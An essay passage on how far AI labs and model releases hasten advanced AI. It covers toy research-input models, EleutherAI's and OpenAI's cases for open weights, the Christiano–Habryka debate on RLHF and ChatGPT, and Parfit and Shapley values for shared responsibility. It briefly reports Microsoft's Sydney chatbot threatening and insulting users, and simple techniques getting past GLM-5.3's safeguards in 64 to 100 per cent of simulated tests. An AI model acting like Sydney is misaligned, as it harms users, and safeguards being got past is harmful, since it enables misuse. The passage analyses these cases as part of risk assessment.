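Sutskever says that SSI is taking a different approach, and has told associates that he has found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had also raised $1.03 billion by March 2026 for an approach unlike that of today's chatbots, as Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports. An idea that nobody else believes in is the least replaceable thing a lab can have, but it is also the most likely to be wrong, since others may have good reason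 to reject it. If Sutskever's approach has a 2 per cent chance of leading to advanced AI three years earlier than other methods would, it brings advanced AI forward by an expected 0.06 years, or 22 days.

### From three flows to a date

A simple model turns all this into an estimate of how much earlier AI arrives because of a lab. Assume that researchers create advanced AI once the whole field's research input, added up over the years, reaches some threshold. A lab raises the total by its net added input, meaning its gross contribution minus whatever the field lost because the lab existed. Then

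hastening in years = net added input ÷ the field's yearly input at arrival

Suppose a new lab does 20 units of research before the threshold. Its staff would have done 12 of those units at other labs, and rivals do 3 fewer units because the new lab outbid them for chips. The lab therefore adds a net 5 units (20 − 12 − 3). If the field is doing 100 units a year by the time AI arrives, the lab brings that arrival forward by 5 / 100 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

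To see why we divide by the field's speed, suppose that without the lab the field would reach the threshold on 1 January 2031. With the lab, the field would have 5 units more than it needs by then. It does 5 units in 18 days at that point, so it would have crossed the threshold about 18 days earlier, in mid-December.

The date on which the lab did its research doesn't affect how much sooner AI arrives. Five units in 2016 might have been half a year's work for the whole field, and people at the time could reasonably have thought the lab was hugely important. But those five units bring AI forward by less than three weeks, because so many more people are working on the problem by the time it arrives. This is the best argument for the view that founders have only a modest effect, and it gets stronger the more the field grows before AI arrives. If the field does 400 units a year at that point,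 the lab's five units bring AI forward by less than five days.

This is a toy model. Real research has no single threshold, and nobody can measure its input in units. The model treats all research as interchangeable, but one good idea may contribute more than a thousand routine experiments, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many people are available. The model also assumes that each lab adds a fixed amount, but a method that everybody adopts keeps adding to progress without further effort from its inventors. If the method makes the rest of the field 1 per cent more productive over 300 units of work, it adds 3 units. The model is still useful because anyone who uses it to argue that "we barely changed the timing" has to say which number they think is small.

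### The investment a lab draws in

The calculation so far leaves out the lab's effect on what other people do. Suppose investors and rivals put in 15 extra units because they saw the lab succeed. Those units bring AI forward by another 0.15 years, or about 55 days. That makes the total 73 days, about three quarters of which comes from work done outside the lab.

In this example, the lab's founders can truthfully say that 75 per cent of their work would have happened anyway, since only 5 of their 20 units were additional. But the lab also led others to produce 15 extra units, so the field ends up with 20 more than it would have had, as many as if none of the founders' work had been replaceable. The usual replaceability argument subtracts the work others would have done without the lab but omits the extra work they did because of it.

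The investment a lab induces can easily be larger than its own spending, because the lab's budget doesn't limit how much others invest. OpenAI's donors gave $137 million in cash. By the end of 2024, big companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. If OpenAI was responsible for just 0.1 per cent of $200 billion, it induced $200 million of investment, more than its donors gave in cash.

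OpenAI wrote in 2024 that "vibrant competition" existed partly because of its progress, and that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organisations. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new research-led labs that raised $40 billion over three years, and calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" for them. Both companies have an interest in this account, since it flatters OpenAI and Radical invests in such labs. But it is plausible, and a lab that admits its work sped up the competition can't easily also claim that it made no difference.

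A new lab can draw more money, staff and ideas into AI in several ways. It shows that an approach works, which spares others the risk of testing it. It frightens rivals into spending more. It trains people who leave to start their own labs, as OpenAI did with the founders of Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines. Its chip orders encourage suppliers to expand. Quarrels can have the same effect. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's complaint that Musk started a competitor after leaving OpenAI and tried to poach OpenAI's staff.

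A lab that gets far ahead may also have the opposite effect for a while, by discouraging others from competing. Radical recalls that after ChatGPT the frontier looked largely settled, because start-ups seemed unable to raise enough money to compete and the leading talent had gathered at a few companies. Judging by the 40 labs that followed, the discouragement didn't last long in this case.

Nor should anyone credit a lab with everything that came after it. If OpenAI had not shown what large language models could do, another company would have done so eventually, and the investors would have come then. Suppose a successful demonstration leads others to do an extra 15 units of research a year, and the next company would have given the same demonstration some time later. Only the research done in the gap counts:

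| Delay before another lab gives the same demonstration | Induced input | Hastening from it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 units | 27 days |
| 1 year | 15 units | 55 days |
| 3 years | 45 units | 164 days |

So replaceability still matters, but it applies to showing the public a good chatbot rather than to the work itself. OpenAI's effect depends heavily on how long Google or somebody else would have taken to do the same, and nobody knows how long that would have been. Measuring the effect by money also overstates it when chips are short. If investors suddenly offer labs another $40 billion and factories can't make more chips, much of the money goes into higher prices, and the extra research comes later.

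### What would change the numbers

| Figure in the example | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Net added input (5 units) | Founding staff came from outside AI; funders had no other AI investments; no other lab was willing to try the idea | Staff had offers from rival labs; funders had a fixed budget for AI; the lab's chips came out of rivals' orders |
| Induced input (15 units) | Rivals' internal documents show them raising budgets in response to the lab; years pass before anyone independently matches its results | Rivals' budgets were already rising just as fast; another company was a few months from the same result |
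| Field's yearly input at arrival (100 units) | Spending and staff keep growing; AI systems take over more of the research | Investment falls; AI arrives sooner, while the field is smaller |

A higher figure in the bottom row means less hastening, since each unit then buys less time.

Some of this evidence exists but is private. Investment firms keep notes on the deals they turned down, and labs know who else was bidding for the people they hired. The documents from Musk's lawsuit are useful because they record what people thought they would do before they knew the outcome. Founders' later recollections are much less reliable, especially when they bear on how guilty the founders should feel.

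The numbers probably differ a lot between an early lab and a late one. When OpenAI began, few investors would consider funding a company to build human-level AI, and afterwards they competed to do so. Someone who founds a similar lab today, with staff from the leading companies and money from investors who already own shares in three of its competitors, will find it hard to bring new people or money into the field. That founder can make the replaceability argument more plausibly than OpenAI's founders could, unless the new lab succeeds with a method that everyone else had ignored. Investors would then have something new to copy, and the 15 units might be far too few.

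## Whether a release only brings forward what others would release

Much of what determines a founder's effect on AI is private. Releases are easier to study because they are public and dated, and rivals often publish something comparable soon afterwards. Anyone who claims others would have released a model or method anyway has to say what would count as the same release: something similar, available to similar people on similar terms, within a stated time.

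The terms of a release make a large difference. A developer can describe a model in a paper, let people use it through the developer's own service, or publish its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier without publishing the weights. A company that wants help with its paperwork could use either model, but only GLM-5.2 would suit a criminal who wants a model that nobody else can monitor.

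How soon a substitute arrives depends on which abilities are compared. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability index. On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. So a company that published the weights of a leading model today could expect an open equivalent within months, but probably not within weeks. As with GPT-4, these gaps may understate the wait for a substitute, because rivals could learn from the leaders' work.

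### EleutherAI's case for publishing language models

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and offered access only through its own service. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers who wanted to build a similar model and let anyone download it.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that OpenAI did more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 when it published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote. It noted that OpenAI had estimated its own lead over imitators at six months at best, and listed six similar models that other organisations had already built. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content was bound to get cheaper, and that this trend would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not."

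But EleutherAI also expected its release to make a big difference to research. Some safety research, such as work on what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and academics couldn't get them from OpenAI. EleutherAI was therefore claiming that dangerous people could get a similar model without its help but researchers could not. This could be true if the dangerous people had enough money to train their own models and the researchers didn't.

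Dangerous people with little money would benefit from a free download as much as any academic. EleutherAI answered that the top one per cent of dangerous actors probably do more than 99 per cent of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. It gave no evidence for these figures, and the argument depends heavily on them. If people who would have such a model anyway do 99 per cent of the damage, publishing the weights adds at most 1 per cent of the total, but it could add up to 20 per cent if those people do only 80 per cent.

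The six models on the list also show only that well-funded organisations could build something like GPT-3, not that any of them would soon have let the public download it. EleutherAI's later accounts of its work suggest that open substitutes were scarce. It now says that in its early years it gave people access to large models "when almost none were public". In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman said that EleutherAI had released the world's first open-source models of this kind, and that three of them had each been the largest open-source language model when they came out. EleutherAI can reasonably take credit for being first by a wide margin, but then it can't also say that someone else was about to do the same.

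EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022, 21 months after the GPT-3 paper, and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Three months later, Meta released OPT-175B, which was as large as GPT-3 and which researchers could obtain. The short gap suggests that EleutherAI was replaceable, but three months is only a minimum for its lead, because Meta's model might have come later or in a different form without EleutherAI. Meta trained the model partly on text from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled and published in 2020. Meta was also responding to the same complaint about closed models that EleutherAI had been making.

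People at EleutherAI later gave a different defence, that their models were so far behind the frontier that releasing them did very little to speed up progress towards general AI. This is more convincing because it doesn't require predicting what others would have released. Frontier companies already had better models and had little to learn from EleutherAI's. The defence doesn't address misuse, though, since spammers don't need a frontier model.

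EleutherAI would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), because no one could know what it might be able to do. With GPT-3, it could point out that such a model already existed and had caused no catastrophe. The organisation that builds the first model of a new size has no such evidence and cannot shift responsibility to someone else's paper.

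### Christiano on training with human feedback

From 2017 to 2020 Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements and made chatbots more useful. He saw it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano defends that work against the charge that it sped up AI.

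He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He called both wild guesses, but said the acceleration was in one sense big and people should not dismiss it.

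Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the speed-up from RLHF was modest. Developers can instead train a model to imitate good answers written by people, which he thought worked nearly as well. As models became more useful, more companies would have had reason to develop RLHF themselves. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and mostly weren't trying to accelerate it. He also thought any delay would have been partly temporary, because companies that underestimated their models for longer would have scaled up faster once they noticed their mistake.

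The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He denied that others were about to do the same. Apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, no other lab working on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training by then. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

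Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to talk to the public rather than to serve software developers, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was concerned about safety and might have been talked out of it. He wanted evidence of RLHF teams at companies that Christiano's work had not influenced.

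In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot that gave some evidence of what a substitute might have looked like. It called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka relied on outside guesses that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney obviously did. Sydney therefore shows only what one company produced in a hurry, and a careful company might have done much better with the same methods.

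#### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka counted $200 billion to $500 billion a year as investment in AI, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano readily accepted that. He estimated that without the ChatGPT release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the money to go directly into building general AI. He also thought there was some chance that the release had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse.

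These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's view implies a much smaller share, because he thought a version without RLHF would have been nearly as popular. They therefore disagreed by a large factor about the effect of RLHF, even though their estimates for the whole release were only a few weeks apart.

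Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect anything has. He thinks that having RLHF earlier let safety researchers move on to harder problems sooner, and that this was worth losing a few days.

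Christiano admitted that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well with models as small as GPT-3. Some of it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He found this the most convincing argument against his impact, because researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. If the follow-up research had to wait for larger models, having RLHF early gained safety researchers less time than he had hoped.

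### How far an earlier release moves later milestones

The immediate effect of an early release is that people get a product sooner. If a company releases a chatbot six months before its rival would have released one just as good, customers get six extra months of use. That advantage ends when the rival's chatbot comes out.

The release can also bring later and more powerful systems forward, in four main ways:

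- It proves that something works, so others stop wasting time on alternatives.
- It lets them copy methods. EleutherAI, for example, based many of its training settings on those in the GPT-3 paper because it couldn't afford to search for good ones itself.
- It attracts attention and money, as new labs also do.
- It sets a precedent for who gets access. In 2019 Leahy decided not to publish his copy of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-2, after people at MIRI persuaded him that doing so would set a bad precedent.

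A closed product such as ChatGPT has its effect mostly by showing what is possible and bringing in money. An open model that is well behind the frontier gives the leading companies little new evidence of what is possible and few methods they lack, but it can greatly change who has access and what people expect developers to publish. A release can therefore matter for misuse while barely affecting when advanced AI arrives, or the reverse.

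Suppose a company releases a model six months before a rival would have released an equivalent, and that 30 per cent of the field's progress in those months depended on the release. Without it, the field would have made only 4.2 months' worth of progress (70 per cent of 6) and would have needed another 1.8 months to reach the same point. A milestone that researchers reach on 1 January 2030 would therefore have come in late February.

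If later milestones depend only on the supply of chips, the answer is zero. Researchers may know more by the time the rival releases its model, but they still have to wait for the same factories to deliver the same chips. The intermediate cases follow from multiplying the lead by the share of progress that depended on the release:

| Lead over the rival | Share of progress that depended on the release | Later milestones move by |
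|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 (chips alone set the pace) | 0 |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 30% | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 100% | 6 months |
| 2 months | 30% | 0.6 months |

The calculation assumes that the two companies' releases are equivalent and that, once the rival has caught up, the field moves at the same speed as it would have without the early release. If so, a developer with a two-week lead can't have brought any later milestone forward by more than two weeks. The assumptions could fail if, for instance, the early release persuades chipmakers to build another factory. Chips would then come sooner, and the effect would keep growing long after the rival's release.

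This helps to explain why Christiano and Habryka reached different answers about ChatGPT. Christiano thought people would have realised how good language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. His estimate of one to four weeks implies that between 7 and 27 per cent of progress in those 15 weeks depended on ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would require 53 to 107 per cent. The upper figure is impossible in this simple model, and even the lower one seems high. So Habryka must either have expected the public to take longer to notice without ChatGPT, or have thought that the race it started would keep the field moving faster for years. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to settle both questions, which are about what Google and Microsoft would have done.

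### OpenAI's test for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It defended the release partly by arguing that people could already download models about as dangerous.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how researchers tested this by training gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and giving it tools such as a web browser. The paper reports that the resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger threshold. In biology, it matched or marginally exceeded the best existing open-weight models. OpenAI therefore concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI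 had tested for these dangers but did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

This argument is better than EleutherAI's because DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published comparable models that offered the same kind of access. Its weak point is the word "significantly". If each developer may publish a model 3 per cent more dangerous than the best one available, 20 such releases in a row make open models 81 per cent more dangerous (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, because each compares its model with the one before. A fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be avoids this problem, and OpenAI also applied one, its "High" threshold. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that asking whether a model advances the open frontier seemed the right rule for a company that had to release open weights at all.

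Thinking Machines, Murati's lab, used a similar test before it published the weights of its Inkling models in July 2026, and also concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". The lab also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit, for example by being easier to customise. Two models with the same score on a test of biological knowledge may not be equally useful to someone with little technical skill, so the scores alone can't show that one replaces the other.

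### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back or make every copy refuse dangerous requests. The first developer to publish weights therefore loses the chance to fix or withdraw the model in response to what it learns before the next developer publishes.

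Releasing a model even slightly before a rival can do a lot of damage if defenders are still fixing the weaknesses it could exploit. Suppose 1,000 companies use software with the same flaw, and defenders fix it at 200 of them each month. In three months, when 400 companies will still be vulnerable, a rival will publish a model that can exploit the flaw. If another developer publishes an equivalent model after two months, 600 will be vulnerable. Publishing only a month earlier exposes 200 more companies to attack, and an attacker who steals their data in that month will still have it when the rival's model comes out.

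Security engineers already face this problem. When a software maker publishes the code for a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could write such exploits for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing. Z.ai seems to have thought that even weeks mattered, since it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

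Anthropic had announced a model with similar hacking abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months later. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think closed models are safer. But the dates are public, and they show how much time defenders can gain when an open substitute is months away.

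Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the increase would have looked like an acceleration rather than a "step change in risk". His evidence was that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But defenders had had months to prepare by then, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. In late October there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view, but admits that he is nervous about it and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

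Defenders of open weights reply that the power to withdraw a model is worth less than it seems. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) points out that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the people everyone worries about were never customers. Other companies publish powerful open models whatever that lab does. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a related argument, that "bad people will get open weights AI regardless", so good people should have it too for their own defence. Both points are strong once an equivalent open model exists. Before then, bad people would still have to wait for one, for roughly six months by that essay's estimate of how far behind open models are.

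The expected lead also depends on how certain the substitute is. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would publish equivalent weights within three months and a 10 per cent chance that nobody would for five years, perhaps because governments step in. The most likely lead is three months, but the expected lead is 8.7 months (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60), and more than two thirds of it comes from the unlikely case. If that case came about, a company could withdraw a model it had kept under its control, but not one whose weights it had published.

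Releasing a model early carries higher stakes where defence is slow. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a vaccine against a new virus can take years to develop, test and distribute. If a model could help someone make such a virus, people would still be years from a defence even if its release were delayed by a few months. The delay would therefore matter more for whether someone used the model in those months than for how well prepared people were. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. A developer who releases a model without dangerous capabilities has little harm to excuse, and so doesn't need to argue that someone else would have published it.

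## How to count contributions when several actors could have done it

When several developers could each have published roughly the same model, each can truthfully say that it would have come out anyway. Suppose five labs each release a model, criminals use the models to do a total of 100 units of damage, and any one of the releases would have been enough for all of it. If one lab had held back, the other four would have made the same damage possible, so each lab's counterfactual impact is 0. But if all five had held back, there would have been no damage, so their combined impact is 100 even though their individual impacts add up to 0.

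A result is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to bring it about. Each cause then has no counterfactual impact, because the result would have happened without it, and the sum of the impacts is too low. The sum can also be too high. If two co-founders build a company that does 100 units of good, and neither could have built it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and together they seem to have done 200. The investment that followed ChatGPT may be a similar case. If it needed both training with human feedback and Google's alarm, each counts as responsible for all of it.

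The individual figures are correct, even though these totals look like mistakes. The definition of counterfactual impact does not make the figures add up across parties, so it is a mistake to treat them as shares of a total.

### How the Shapley value divides a joint result

The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematical study of cooperation, divides a joint result into shares that do add up. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and note how much the result changes as each one joins. A party's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every possible order of joining. If v(S) is what a group S would achieve without anyone else, then

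Shapley value of a party = average over all orders of [v(those before it, plus the party) − v(those before it)]

With the five labs, whichever joins first adds 100 and the rest add nothing. Each lab comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its value is 24 × 100 / 120 = 20. With the two co-founders, the first to join adds nothing, since one founder can't build the company, and the second adds 100. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 50.

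The same method works for dates. Suppose that without labs A and B, researchers elsewhere would reach some milestone at month 60. Lab B alone would reach it at month 12, and lab A would reach it at month 6 whether or not B exists. Together, the two labs bring the milestone forward by 54 months. A's counterfactual impact is 6 months, because without A the milestone would have come at month 12, and B's is 0, because without B it would still have come at month 6.

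| Order of joining | Months A adds | Months B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 − 6 = 54 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 54 |
| B, then A | 12 − 6 = 6 | 60 − 12 = 48 | 54 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 24 | 54 |

A quicker way to get these figures is to separate the 54 months into 48 that either lab could have supplied and 6 that only A could have supplied. The Shapley value splits the 48 equally between the labs and gives A all of the 6. The counterfactual figures include only the 6, so if A and B each report their counterfactual impact honestly, their reports leave out the other 48 months, which are eight ninths of the speedup.

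### Parfit on harms that people do together

It would be strange if five labs could do 100 units of damage together without any of them doing anything wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a simpler case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes the man worse off. If only the effects of one's own act could make it wrong, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes the killing of Julius Caesar similarly. The conspirators kill him collectively, but he would still have died if Brutus had not stabbed him.

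Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off, if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On this view, all five labs may have acted wrongly even though each had a counterfactual impact of 0.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the set. The man would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire an accomplice. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shooting, that group is X and Y. In the lab example, it is all five labs, because any one of them would have made the damage possible by itself.

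This rule doesn't always pick out one group. In another of Parfit's cases, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and five do. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, but there are ten such pairs and no reason to choose one over another. Parfit answers that someone who believes a group doing good already has enough members has no moral reason to join it. He states this only for benefits. If it also applied to harms, a sixth lab that knew five others were going ahead would have no reason to stay out, which is the excuse he was trying to rule out.

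Parfit's rule fits an employee with a willing replacement even less well than it fits labs that all went ahead. Suppose Dana takes a harmful job that Eli would otherwise have taken. Only a refusal by both would have prevented the harm, so the smallest group seems to include Eli, who never did the work. If the group includes only people who did the work, it is Dana alone, but her refusal would not have prevented the harm.

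Parfit later changed his mind. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He now thought that X and Y acted wrongly together, but that neither did so individually in the "objective" sense, which concerns what someone who knew all the relevant facts ought to do. Whether to blame them depends instead on what each had reason to believe and was trying to do. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and it would be fair to punish each as a murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot.

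The point about agreements applies to AI companies too. A lab that helped start a race can't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals are now racing, because it is partly responsible for their racing.

The case is hardest when nobody has agreed to anything and each person expects the others to go ahead. Parfit thinks that if holding back has no downside, each should do it as long as there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. But if holding back alone has a downside, someone who does so may make things slightly worse. This revised view depends much less on deciding who belongs to the group, though it also provides a weaker argument against a lab that is certain its rivals will continue.

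Philosophers still disagree about Parfit's original argument. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists need to avoid the error Parfit described. Ben Eggleston thinks they do, but that Parfit's way of avoiding it commits him to giving moral weight to mere participation. The article argues that one can accept that an act is wrong as part of a harmful set without giving mere participation any weight.

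### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He points out that it is the only rule with these properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Equivalent parties get equal shares.
- A party that would add nothing in any combination gets nothing.
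- The value of two steps taken together is the sum of their separate values. Sempere takes this to mean that it doesn't matter who acted first.

He thinks counterfactual impact gives the wrong answer about Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Each has a counterfactual impact of 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit. He also imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 and publish it, when the first copy alone would do 10 million units of damage. No one person makes a difference, but each has a Shapley value of −1 million.

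His practical argument is about two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both pay for P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, since P needs them both. If one pays for Q and the other for R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. They may therefore both prefer P, although Q and R would do 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so Shapley values favour Q and R. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* similarly argues that counterfactual reasoning, as people in effective altruism practise it, is biased against cooperation.

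#### When other people's choices are fixed

Critics replied that it matters whether Bob has already paid. If he has given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice can complete P, for a total of 15 units, or fund Q, for a total of 10. She should complete P, which has the higher counterfactual impact. If she compared her original Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she would fund Q and waste Bob's money. Defenders of the Shapley value can correctly say that Bob is no longer a player once he has paid, so Alice's value for completing P is the full 15. But with only one player, the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact.

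If neither has paid yet, they have a coordination problem of a kind Parfit discusses in his draft. When both choose P, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, but together they could have done better. They can solve this by talking. If they can't talk, Parfit thinks each should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, and do the same. A counterfactual estimate that includes this prediction gives the right answer.

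Two of Parfit's rescue cases show that maximising your own Shapley value can lead you to make the wrong choice. In one, four people are ready to save a hundred miners, and a fifth, Rosa, could save ten people somewhere else. If she joins the four, each of the five has a Shapley value of 20, which is more than the 10 she would get elsewhere. If she maximises her Shapley value, she therefore joins them, and ten people die needlessly. Her counterfactual impact would be 0 if she joined the four and 10 if she went elsewhere, so maximising that would correctly lead her to save the ten.

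Now suppose that only three others are on the platform, so the rescue would fail without Rosa, and that she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her Shapley value is 25 if she stays and 50 if she goes, but if she goes, a hundred people die and only fifty are saved. Counterfactual impact is again the right guide, since hers is 100 if she stays.

Sempere ends by asking whether the Shapley value is ever clearly nonsensical in a case where another measure gives the right answer. The Shapley value fails as a guide to action in both of Rosa's cases. Those cases also contradict Sempere's informal argument that people who each maximise their own Shapley value per dollar will together achieve the most good.

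One supporter of Shapley values conceded on the EA Forum that they were the wrong tool for choosing what to do, but complained that telling people to model counterfactuals better doesn't explain how to cooperate. That complaint is fair, because estimates of what others will do are least reliable when those others are also trying to predict what everyone else will do.

### The shares depend on who counts as a player

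Suppose a third lab, C, would also have reached the milestone at month 12. Three labs could now have supplied the 48 months, so each gets 16 of them, and A's Shapley value falls from 30 to 22 (16 + 6). Its counterfactual impact is still 6. If B and C merge, A's Shapley value returns to 30, even though A's research is the same in all three cases.

A company's share also depends on whether we count it as one party or several. Suppose either of two labs could have caused 100 units of harm, so each has a share of 50. Now count one lab as two departments, both of which it needed to cause the harm. If we add the three parties one at a time, there are six possible orders. Adding the undivided lab makes the harm occur in four of them, and adding each department does so in one, so the shares become about 67, 17 and 17. A company could therefore cut its share of the harm from a half to a third by listing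 its departments separately.

Sempere acknowledges this problem and gives an invented example from India. A state government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of its 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35 per cent by sending reminders, at a cost of $100,000. If the government counts as one party, the charity spends $0.40 for each vaccination credited to it. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the figure rises to $2.20. The charity still looks better value than the government, but its cost per vaccination is more than five times as high as when the government counts as one party.

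It is also unclear whether to include people who would have helped but did nothing. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation pays $1 million for bed nets. If it hadn't, the British aid department would have paid $500,000, which it had no other use for. The department gets a Shapley value of $250,000 for nets it didn't buy. Lab B's 24 months are similar, since Lab A reached the milestone before B would have.

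The same thing happens with jobs. Suppose a job does 100 units of good and three equally good applicants have nothing else to do. The employer's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's, including the two who are turned down, is 8.3. With seven applicants, the employer gets 87.5 and each applicant 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six.) Sempere reasonably concludes that much of the credit for a replaceable person's work belongs to whoever created the job. If the work is harmful, this puts more responsibility on a lab's founders than on its engineers. But it also gives a rejected applicant the same share of the harm as the engineer who did the work, which is hard to accept.

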